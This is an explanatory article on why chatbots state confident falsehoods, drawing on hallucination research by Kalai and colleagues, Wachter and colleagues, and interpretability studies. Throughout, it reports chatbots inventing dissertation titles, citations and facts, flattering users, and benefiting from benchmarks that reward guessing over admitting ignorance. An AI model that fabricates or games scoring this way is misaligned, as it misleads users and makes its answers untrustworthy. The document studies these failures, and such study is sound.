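# Confident fabrication by chatbots and their persistence in defending false claims

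## What counts as fabrication, and how does it differ from ordinary misinformation?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn the patterns of written language from very large collections of text. People use them to look things up, and the answers are often right. Sometimes a chatbot invents a book, a court case or an accusation against a real person, and presents it in the same tone as its correct answers. When the user objects, the chatbot may retract the claim or defend it with new false evidence.

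Researchers usually call a chatbot's confident false statements hallucinations. Fabrication is a narrower term for a specific false statement that the model produced itself and did not take from a source. Misinformation is a false claim already circulating among people, which a chatbot may repeat. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how a chatbot composes an answer.

### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

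A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and goes round again until the answer is finished. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

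Here each $w_i$ is a token, and the bar means "given everything before it". The model doesn't look anything up in this loop. If the training text repeated a fact many times, the right tokens will probably get high probability. If the fact appeared once or never, the model still has to produce a token, and the most likely ones are those that resemble the right kind of answer.

Developers build the model in two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns to predict the next token across a large corpus. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) points out that this corpus contains only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a common method, in which developers first train the model on good sample answers. They then ask people to compare pairs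 of answers, and train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model. One side effect is sycophancy, a learned tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

When someone uses the finished chatbot, the model continues the text of the conversation so far, which is called its *context*. The context includes the user's messages, the chatbot's earlier replies and any documents that a search tool has found and supplied (*retrieval*). A false claim in the first reply therefore becomes part of the text that the model continues when it writes the second. A user's objection is added to the context too, but nothing in the basic loop forces a check of the facts.

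### One dissertation, three titles

On 9 May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, is the paper's first author, so the right answer was not in doubt. His 2001 dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University is titled *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*.

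ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama, a model from Meta, gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. None of the three had searched the web. (OpenAI's announcement of the paper tells the story a little differently, with a single chatbot giving three wrong titles.)

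The models probably fabricated these answers rather than repeating an error from their training data. Kalai and colleagues did not check whether any web page carries one of the false titles, so the absence of a source is an inference, though a strong one. The answers differ on the title, the year and even the university, so copying could explain them only if the training data contained three separate false records of one computer scientist's thesis. It is much more plausible that each model made up a title of the sort such a person might have written.

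Each model also gave an exact title, year and institution, which is what a reader would expect from somebody who had looked them up. A vague reply, such as "something on machine learning theory", would have been true. ChatGPT's answer is the most misleading because much of it is nearly right. The university is correct, the year is off by one, and the title shares several words with the real one. None of the answers, as the paper prints them, includes a "probably" or any other sign of doubt.

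Newer models did the same thing six months later. In November 2025, the same team asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three unrelated, wrong expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*). None of the chatbots asked where the user had seen the letters, as a sensible assistant would have done with four initials and no context.

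### The vocabulary

Researchers define *hallucination* in different ways. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative that covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A chatbot that repeats a popular myth from its training data is hallucinating under the first definition but not the second. A chatbot that guesses a stranger's birthday correctly by chance is hallucinating only under the second. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (2025) also includes logical inconsistency in the term.

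Some hallucinations contradict the prompt itself. When Kalai and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. These answers are false and specific, and no source contains them, so they technically fit the definition of fabrication. But they are more like counting errors than invented facts, and the user can check them by looking at the word.

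*Confabulation* is a narrower term. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) uses it for an answer that a model gives without enough knowledge to support it, so that the answer is arbitrary or changes when the question is repeated. In one clear example, a DeepSeek model was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, and it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts. The real date is in autumn.

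Li and Du treat confabulation and fabrication as the same thing in short question-answering. The two largely overlap, but some fabrications stay the same from one answer to the next. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, cite research on coding assistants that repeatedly recommend the same non-existent software package. Asking twice would not expose this kind of fabrication.

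*Abstention* means declining to answer or replying "I don't know". For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts replies into correct answers, errors and abstentions, and considers an error worse than an abstention. In all the fabrications above, the chatbot gave an answer when abstaining would have served the user better.

*Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster, for example, is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A chatbot's probabilities can carry usable information about its uncertainty that is entirely missing from the prose people read, as DeVilling illustrates with an imaginary quiz. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of fifty answers and gets thirty-five right. Its calibration is perfect, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", the user can't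 tell which fifteen are wrong.

### Misinformation, lies and mistakes

False statements were common long before chatbots, and people have habits for dealing with them. Those habits work poorly against chatbot fabrication.

| | Fabrication | Repeated misinformation | Lie | Occasional human mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The model composes it while answering | Other people put it into circulation earlier | The speaker states what they believe to be false | A slip of memory, a misreading, a bad guess |
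| Intent | No evident aim to deceive | Usually none in whoever repeats it; the originator may have had one | To deceive | None |
| Shared text to correct | Usually none outside one user's conversation | Yes: an article, a post, a video | Sometimes, if the liar published it | Sometimes, if the person wrote it down |
| Variation between users | Often large, even between two attempts by one user | Small: the wording shifts and the claim stays | Usually small, since a liar tries to keep the story straight | People err differently, but one person tends to repeat the same error |
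| Response to a challenge | Unpredictable: retraction, defence or a fresh invention | The repeater can often name a source, which others can examine | The liar knows the truth and has a motive to hold out | The person can usually say where the idea came from, and can go and check |

The lack of a shared text probably matters most in practice. A false rumour about a vaccine appears on pages that fact-checkers can find, and one good rebuttal serves everyone who has seen it. Nobody could have rebutted "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" before a chatbot produced the title, and the next user may well get a different one. Corrections have to be made one conversation at a time, and the person best placed to make them is often the user, who asked because they didn't know the answer.

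Fabrication appears to differ from lying in intent. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account, which DeVilling adopts, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Nothing in the dissertation case suggests that the models had the real title and concealed it. But whether a model can ever lie, or "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense of not caring what is true, depends on what happens inside it.

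Students bluff in written exams, as Kalai and colleagues observe, and a bluffed answer has much in common with a chatbot's invented thesis title. The difference shows when somebody asks a follow-up question. A person who has misremembered a date can usually say something about where the memory came from. In an exchange from October 2024 that DeVilling reproduces, a commercial chatbot gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. The user pointed out that it had no access to real-time data, and the chatbot agreed at once and apologised. It was right to retract the answer, but it did not explain where 3:47 had come from, and there was probably no explanation to give. This is a single exchange, and the user had already supplied the reason for doubt, so it is weak evidence of what chatbots usually do when challenged.

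### Cases that blur the line

A chatbot that finds a false claim on a web page and summarises it faithfully is repeating misinformation. The user is still misled, but the error can be traced to a page whose author can be contacted. Errors are harder to trace when the chatbot answers without searching. Pretraining corpora contain many errors, and base models reproduce some of them, so a false answer may be copied or invented, and the text looks the same either way. Searching for the claim helps distinguish the two, as does asking again in a new conversation to see whether the answer changes, but neither test is conclusive.

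A chatbot can also cite a real source for an invented claim. In December 2023 Wachter and colleagues asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted. Bing described a political scandal and linked to a genuine *Financial Times* article about the recent troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump, having confused the two men. Responsibility is hard to assign because the question introduced the false indictment and the article supplied material for the answer. But the article did not contain Bing's claim, so the claim counts as fabrication. The working link makes it worse, since many readers will take a link as proof and not open it.

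Requests for make-believe are another grey area. In one case that DeVilling presents as fabrication, a user asked for code using a "hypothetical" library named FastJSON, and the chatbot wrote it. Calling this fabrication seems harsh, because the user had nearly said that the library was imaginary. The chatbot's subsequent claim that FastJSON was significantly faster than the standard tool is a better example of fabrication.

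Fabrications can also change category over time. Once somebody posts an invented claim on a web page, the next chatbot to repeat it is passing on misinformation. Attackers can also upload malicious code under the name of a software package that a chatbot invented, so that the chatbot's recommendation then points to a real and dangerous package.

### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute consider obvious inventions less dangerous than answers that are slightly wrong, one-sided or too sure of themselves in ways that only an expert would notice. They call this *careless speech*. Text qualifies if it answers a factual prompt in a form that an average user would reasonably take as true and has at least one of seven faults: inaccurate or invented facts, reliance on a single viewpoint, missing context, no signs of uncertainty, no references, references that are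 not based on the text they cite, or an inaccurate summary of a real document.

The case for a new category rests on gaps in existing law and policy. Law on harmful speech mostly deals with acute injuries to particular people, such as a ruined reputation or a leak of private data. Policy on false information sorts it by intent. The European Commission defines disinformation as false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive or to gain by it, and misinformation as such content shared without harmful intent, for example among friends in good faith. A company that runs a chatbot presumably doesn't intend to mislead its users. Yet users still come away with false beliefs, which Wachter and colleagues count as a harm in itself, and across millions of conversations shared knowledge gets worse.

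The best illustration from Wachter and colleagues is the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by replacing English words with Scots ones from a dictionary. He was an enthusiast, and few people read the pages closely enough to object. The pages gave the false impression that Scots is English in a funny accent. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it wrote as though this were true, although nobody involved had set out to deceive anyone.

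The Commission's definition of misinformation already covers falsehoods that people pass on innocently, so intent matters less to the distinction. The definition fits fabrication poorly because a machine composes the statement for one reader and nobody passes it on. It also leaves out answers that are accurate as far as they go but omit something important.

The strongest objection is that the definition is far too broad. Wachter and colleagues offer the year of President Kennedy's assassination as an example of a factual prompt. Read literally, their definition counts a chatbot's reply of "1963" as careless speech because it gives no reference. Nearly every encyclopedia-style answer that leaves something out would also qualify. The definition therefore puts a correct date without a footnote in the same category as an invented dissertation, although only the invention misleads the reader.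 Wachter and colleagues concede that observers can justifiably disagree about whether a given output qualifies, and that the long-term harms are hard to measure. They want to base a legal duty on the concept, but it is hard to see how a company or a court could tell whether that duty had been met.

Wachter and colleagues answer the fear that a duty of truth would put someone in charge of truth by saying that no single body should be its "sole arbiter". The duty they propose concerns procedure: drawing on a range of sources, reporting openly on how developers align models with the facts, and involving the public. On measurement, they compare careless speech to environmental damage, which can be serious in total even though no individual can point to their share of it. The comparison is fair, except that environmental regulators can measure emissions. When they wrote, the evidence that errors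 compound as models train on each other's output came mainly from image systems, and they suggested that the same was likely for text.

None of this undermines their central observation that a false statement can do harm even when no one intends to deceive. The problem is the other six faults. For counting false answers, or holding a company accountable for one, it is more useful to ask only whether the model produced a specific, false claim that came from no source.

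## Why does training produce confident false statements?

Kalai and colleagues, who asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, give the most developed answer. They argue that pretraining pushes a base model towards plausible errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. Post-training should remove those errors, but they argue that many of them survive because developers judge models by tests on which guessing raises the score. They prove the claim about pretraining as a theorem, while the claim about tests is an argument about incentives, for which the direct evidence is weaker.

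Kalai and colleagues released this account as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. The central mathematics is the same in both, although the numbering differs (Corollary 1 in the preprint is Theorem 1 in *Nature*). The revision adds experiments on grading and omits the preprint's list of lesser causes and a passage arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

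### Sorting true statements from false ones

Recognising a good answer is usually easier than producing one. Kalai and colleagues use this to turn a question about producing answers into one about classifying them as good or bad, which statisticians understand much better.

The theory covers a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish. Valid texts, including "I don't know", form a set $V$, and texts that contain an error form a set $E$. The training text comes from a probability distribution $p$. The theory assumes clean data, so $p$ gives no probability to anything in $E$. The base model is another distribution, $\hat p$, fitted to samples from $p$ during pretraining. Its error rate, $\mathrm{err}$, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$.

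In a hypothetical exam called *Is-It-Valid*, the examiner tosses a fair coin. On heads, the examiner draws a text from $p$, which will be valid. On tails, the examiner picks a text from $E$, with every false text equally likely. The candidate has to say whether the text is valid.

Nobody builds base models to sit this exam, but a base model gives every text a probability, and that is enough to make a classifier. Call a text valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of texts in $E$, and call it an error otherwise. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share of exam questions that this rule gets wrong. Then for any base model,

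$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones. It is tiny for most facts. A person, for example, has one true birthday and 364 false ones. The miscalibration $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model writes texts that it rates above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. In symbols, $\delta = |\hat p(T)-p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of those texts.

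Suppose the classifier gets 10% of the exam wrong, $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364 and $\delta$ is 0.01. The model's error rate, meaning how often it writes a false statement, is then at least $0.20 - 0.003 - 0.01$, or about 0.19.

The factor of two comes from the coin. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are false texts that it accepts. Each appears in the exam with probability only $1/(2|E|)$, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as often. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects, and the coin halves their chance of appearing too. A calibrated model generates texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Very little of that probability can fall on valid texts, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$, so the rest must fall on errors.

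A single stranger's birthday shows how tight the bound can be. If the date never appeared in training, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It is wrong only about the true date, which comes up half the time, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No text is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $1-1/364$ and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

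### The escape through miscalibration

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error, and the bound allows for this by subtracting $\delta$. Suppose 5% of the training responses are "I don't know". The model gives that reply 100% of the time, so $\delta$ is 0.95, which cancels the entire misclassification term. Any model that avoids errors on facts it can't learn must also be badly calibrated.

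Pretraining closes off this escape. It adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal L(\hat p)=\mathbb E_{x\sim p}[-\log \hat p(x)]$, which is large when the model gives low probability to text that actually occurs. Take a model, multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor $s$, and rescale so that everything still adds up to one. Kalai and colleagues show that

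$$\delta=\left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal L(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}.$$

So if $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss, which means training has not yet minimized it. The argument holds for any model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, as large networks presumably are.

OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 are consistent with the theory. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after reinforcement learning. However, the theory is about writing free text, which is quite different from picking a letter from A to D.

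### Facts that appear once

When facts follow a rule, as in spelling or simple arithmetic, a good enough model can learn to tell valid statements from invalid ones, and the bound gives no reason to expect errors. Errors are expected with arbitrary facts, which follow no such rule. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but if the same predictor writes such sentences by itself, most of them will be false.

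A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate what share of arbitrary facts the training data missed. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, then about 20% of further birthday facts from the same source will be new to the model. It can only guess at those, and nearly every guess will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

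The errors fall on birthdays that never appeared in the training data. The birthdays that appeared once only help to estimate how many never appeared, and the theory allows the model to remember the ones it saw once perfectly.

The full result is a little weaker than the slogan. Let $\mathrm{sr}$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once, and let $|E_c|$ be the number of false answers to a question $c$. With a probability of at least 99%,

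$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta .$$

With $\mathrm{sr}=0.2$, perfect calibration and a million training examples about birthdays, the lower bound on the error rate is just under 8%. With a billion examples it is 19%, so the simple figure of 20% is approximately right only for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. Its error rate stays close to the share of facts seen once, so the bound could not be much higher.

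Cleaning the training data would not lower this minimum error rate, because the theorem already assumes clean data. Mistakes copied from real corpora add to it. Adding "I don't know" replies to the corpus would not help much either, since the minimum holds even when the training data includes them. A model learns from the corpus how often writers admit ignorance about a question, which has little to do with which facts the model is missing.

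This part of the theory is convincing for birthdays but much less so for the fabrications that made chatbots notorious, such as invented publications. Authors want people to notice their work, so the title of a book or article tends to appear on their personal page and CV, in several indexes and in other people's references. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent publications. Yet models do invent them, as with the false dissertation titles.

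Kalai and colleagues attribute such cases to poor models, which either cannot represent the facts well or have not fitted them well. The simplest example is the trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, because the pronoun is too far back. If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" have a similar cause, because the model receives the word in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. A related model that spelled the word out before answering counted reliably.

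"Poor model" is too broad a label to predict how often a given model should invent a reference. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a more specific explanation based on limited memory. It sets aside unseen facts and considers a closed world, where the most compact way to store which statements are true will also accept some false ones. Kalai and Vempala had also named limited capacity as a possible cause of invented references. Limited capacity seems to explain a false book title better than missing data does.

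### Tests on which guessing pays

Post-training removes many of a base model's errors. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining fabrications to how the field scores models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know." If a model has a probability $q$ of being right, a guess earns $q$ points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A model that guesses a thousand unknown birthdays will get about three right and 997 wrong, and it will still score higher than a model that abstains every time.

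The *Nature* version adds the best illustration, a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. Most people would rather use GPT-5-mini, which makes about a quarter as many errors, but a ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead. When the instructions told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the original comparison came from abstaining more often rather than from knowing less.

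Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten benchmarks that appear on prominent leaderboards or are widely used. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to mark real user chats out of ten. Its rubric gives an unhelpful reply 3 or 4 and a fair one with some factual errors 5 or 6, so admitting ignorance may score lower than a partly invented answer.

In February 2026, researchers tested a simple way to reduce errors. Four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, for example from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 37% to 34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore leave the remedy out, whereas scoring rules that penalise errors favour it.

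Guessing clearly scores better than abstaining when answers are graded only as right or wrong. It is less certain that this grading leads developers to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and algorithms. This is plausible, but they did not train the same model under two grading schemes and compare the results. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it gives up accuracy in order to abstain, so developers can evidently resist the incentive to reward guessing.

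More direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a question and training makes the successful ones more likely. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studied the common practice of rewarding only the final answer. Models now often write a long chain of reasoning before answering, and this reasoning can contain false statements even when the final answer is correct. In the paper's example, a model correctly names Mount Everest after stating that the mountain is in Arizona. The reward then reinforces the whole text, including the false statement about Arizona.

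Researchers trained six open models on factual questions, picked out false statements from successful attempts, and used multiple-choice questions to check whether later versions of the model recalled them. Recall rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements on questions outside the training set, which earned no reward. Whether the model had corrected itself within its chain of thought made almost no difference. Rewarding a false statement also made the model less likely to abstain from it later, by 7.23% on average.

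The effect is modest, and picking a false option from a list is different from volunteering it in conversation. However, the models also gave the false statements themselves a higher probability after training. The largest model had 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. But the experiment shows how post-training can add false beliefs, while Kalai and colleagues describe only a failure to remove them. It may also help explain why some fabrications are the same every time.

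### Raters who trust a confident tone

Test scores reward giving an answer, but this doesn't explain the confident tone, because "Possibly 3 July" would score as well as "3 July" on most tests. The human ratings used in post-training probably contribute more to that tone.

Evidence suggests that people are poor judges of confident text. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had models answer in a more or less assertive style, then compared the errors found by crowdworkers with those found by experts. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. In the less assertive answers, they reported more factual errors than in ordinary answers, while the experts found fewer. Training on ratings like these would teach a model that a firm tone earns approval whether or not the content is right. The instruction to be less assertive also raised the rate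 of unwanted refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

Consistent with this, *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's text is and how certain the model is by an internal measure. Readers notice the tone, since their ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.55 with the study's automatic measure, but it carries almost no information about the model's certainty. Neither study trained a model on biased ratings to test the effect, so the claim that raters' bias shapes a model's tone remains an inference.

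### Does the theory predict real error rates?

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how a model's errors relate to the share of training facts that appear only once. They began with bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, and trained them on 10,000 film records listing actors, director, genre and year. They controlled the share of records that appeared only once by repeating some records more than others. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about zero to about 50%.

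If calibration forces errors, making a model less calibrated should reduce them. Experiments partly support this other half of the theory too. Miao and Kearns trained small language models on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training, which made the models overconfident about them. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40% in one model, T5-small. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

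Miao and Kearns considered using the bound as an equation to predict error rates but decided against it because the coefficients varied too much between models and datasets. Their models are also tiny by today's standards. The published paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", evidently Kalai and Vempala, whose theory it tests. That doesn't make the results wrong, but an independent replication on larger models would be stronger evidence.

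For a deployed chatbot the theory gives no usable number. The bound applies to base models, and post-training can make $\delta$ large enough to wipe it out. Outsiders don't know what share of the facts in a commercial training corpus appear once. Users also ask about different things from those that the corpus dwells on, and many chatbots can now search the web. (Search does not change the incentive, as the preprint points out, because a guess still scores better whenever the search finds nothing.)

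The theorem on facts seen once also rests on a strict assumption, that every answer is random and unrelated to every other. This fits birthdays, but most facts are partly predictable. A computer scientist's thesis, for example, is unlikely to be about medieval poetry. The theory also counts a biography as one error whether it has one wrong date or is entirely invented. It is best read as an explanation of which kinds of fact are risky, with error rates taken from measurement.

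### Is hallucination inevitable?

Headlines about this research often say that chatbots will always hallucinate. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) set out to prove this for every language model that a computer could run. Kalai and Vempala's paper is a weaker basis for the claim. Its title encourages that reading, but they warn in the text against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

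Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. All the models in a computable family, at every stage of their training, can be listed as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, and all possible questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. The correct answer to question $s_i$ is then defined to be anything other than model $h_i$'s reply, so $h_0$ is wrong about $s_0$, $h_1$ is wrong about $s_1$, and so on. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

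The mathematics is sound, but it proves less than the title suggests. The "truth" in the proof is a function built to contradict the models. Nothing shows that the facts people ask about are like that. A birthday, for example, is not hard to compute. Models cannot solve some real problems, and Xu and colleagues list several from logic and mathematics that would take too long or have no general method of solution. They acknowledge that their result does not cover errors on problems a model is able to solve, and most complaints about chatbots concern such errors. The result also doesn't apply to a model that can consult a database.

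Inevitable errors need not be frequent, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be right almost always if hardly anyone asks those questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this point in its title. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) makes a narrower case for inevitability by tying it to an open world.

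Kalai and colleagues answer with the example of a system that combines a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues had anticipated this, and they agree that a model which never answers an unfamiliar question is safe. They claim only that a model that answers questions outside its training data will get something wrong in some possible world. (Their formal definition is stricter, since it counts any reply that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".) The two groups hardly disagree about the facts, but Xu and colleagues are discussing a general problem-solver that must answer, while Kalai and colleagues are discussing a system that may decline.

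Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model that keeps answering unfamiliar questions cannot avoid errors by giving up calibration. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model says something absent from its training data. A model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data will not prevent this as long as the innovation continues. The result depends mainly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which means a model can only guess when it goes beyond its data. That assumption does not hold in arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can correctly work out sums it has never seen.

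So a chatbot can avoid fabrication by abstaining, and in a talk on the paper by Kalai and colleagues, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce the fabrication rate to zero. The practical question is how many correct answers would be lost as well. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that good calibration does not determine how many. If a model has the same confidence in every answer, as in the imaginary quiz of fifty questions, its confidence cannot be used to choose which answers to withhold.

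Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut that to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. This loss depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The simulated model scored 0.71, and published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Even at 0.85, the model would lose about 28% of its correct answers. The loss drops below 5% only at 0.95 or more, well above anything they found for questions of this kind.

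## Does a model know when it is making something up?

A model can avoid fabrication by abstaining only if something distinguishes the facts it has from those it is about to invent. In a weak sense, a model knows it is making something up if its internal activity or the pattern of its answers indicates this. In a stronger sense, it knows only if it treats a statement as false while presenting it as true. Experiments on several models support the weak sense, although the signal is noisy and often doesn't change the answer. Evidence for the stronger sense is rare and open to dispute.

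### Familiar names

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They often look for *features*, patterns of activity that appear when the text concerns a particular thing, such as basketball or an unfamiliar surname. They can also strengthen or weaken a feature and see whether the model's answer changes.

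Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. When the model continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a base model would, it wrote "Pickleball", but when a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it declined to answer.

The model declines to answer by default. A group of features that promote "I can't answer" becomes active whenever the text is formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, whatever the question. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for well-known people and things also become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. To test this account, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model then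 said, quite consistently, that Batkin plays chess.

The same mechanism can misfire without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher, it declined. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known people and known answers, which held back the default refusal even though the model had no correct title ready, and the model then produced a likely one. When the researchers suppressed the known-name features, the "can't answer" features grew stronger until the model declined.

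This is a good explanation of why chatbots invent details about people whose names are familiar but whose biographies are not. It may also explain the false titles that chatbots gave for Adam Kalai's dissertation, since his name appears on many papers, although nobody has traced those answers. But the evidence comes from a few short prompts, and Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The artificial changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. One prediction failed, because switching on the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

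Other models contain something similar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's open Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into separate features, to find features that respond to only one of the two groups. The features that best separated known from unknown items did so for all four kinds of item. One responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

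To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers added them to the model's activity:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d .$$

Here $x$ is the model's activity at one token, $d$ is the direction of the feature and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Adding the unknown-item feature made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown items. In one example it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-item feature made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. But on average the known-item feature reduced refusals only slightly. The pushes were about twice the size of the model's normal activity.

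The researchers found these features in the base model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Pretraining apparently produces a signal for familiarity, and post-training connects it to the words "I don't know". A base model that guesses an unfamiliar person's birthday may therefore already contain a signal that the person is unfamiliar.

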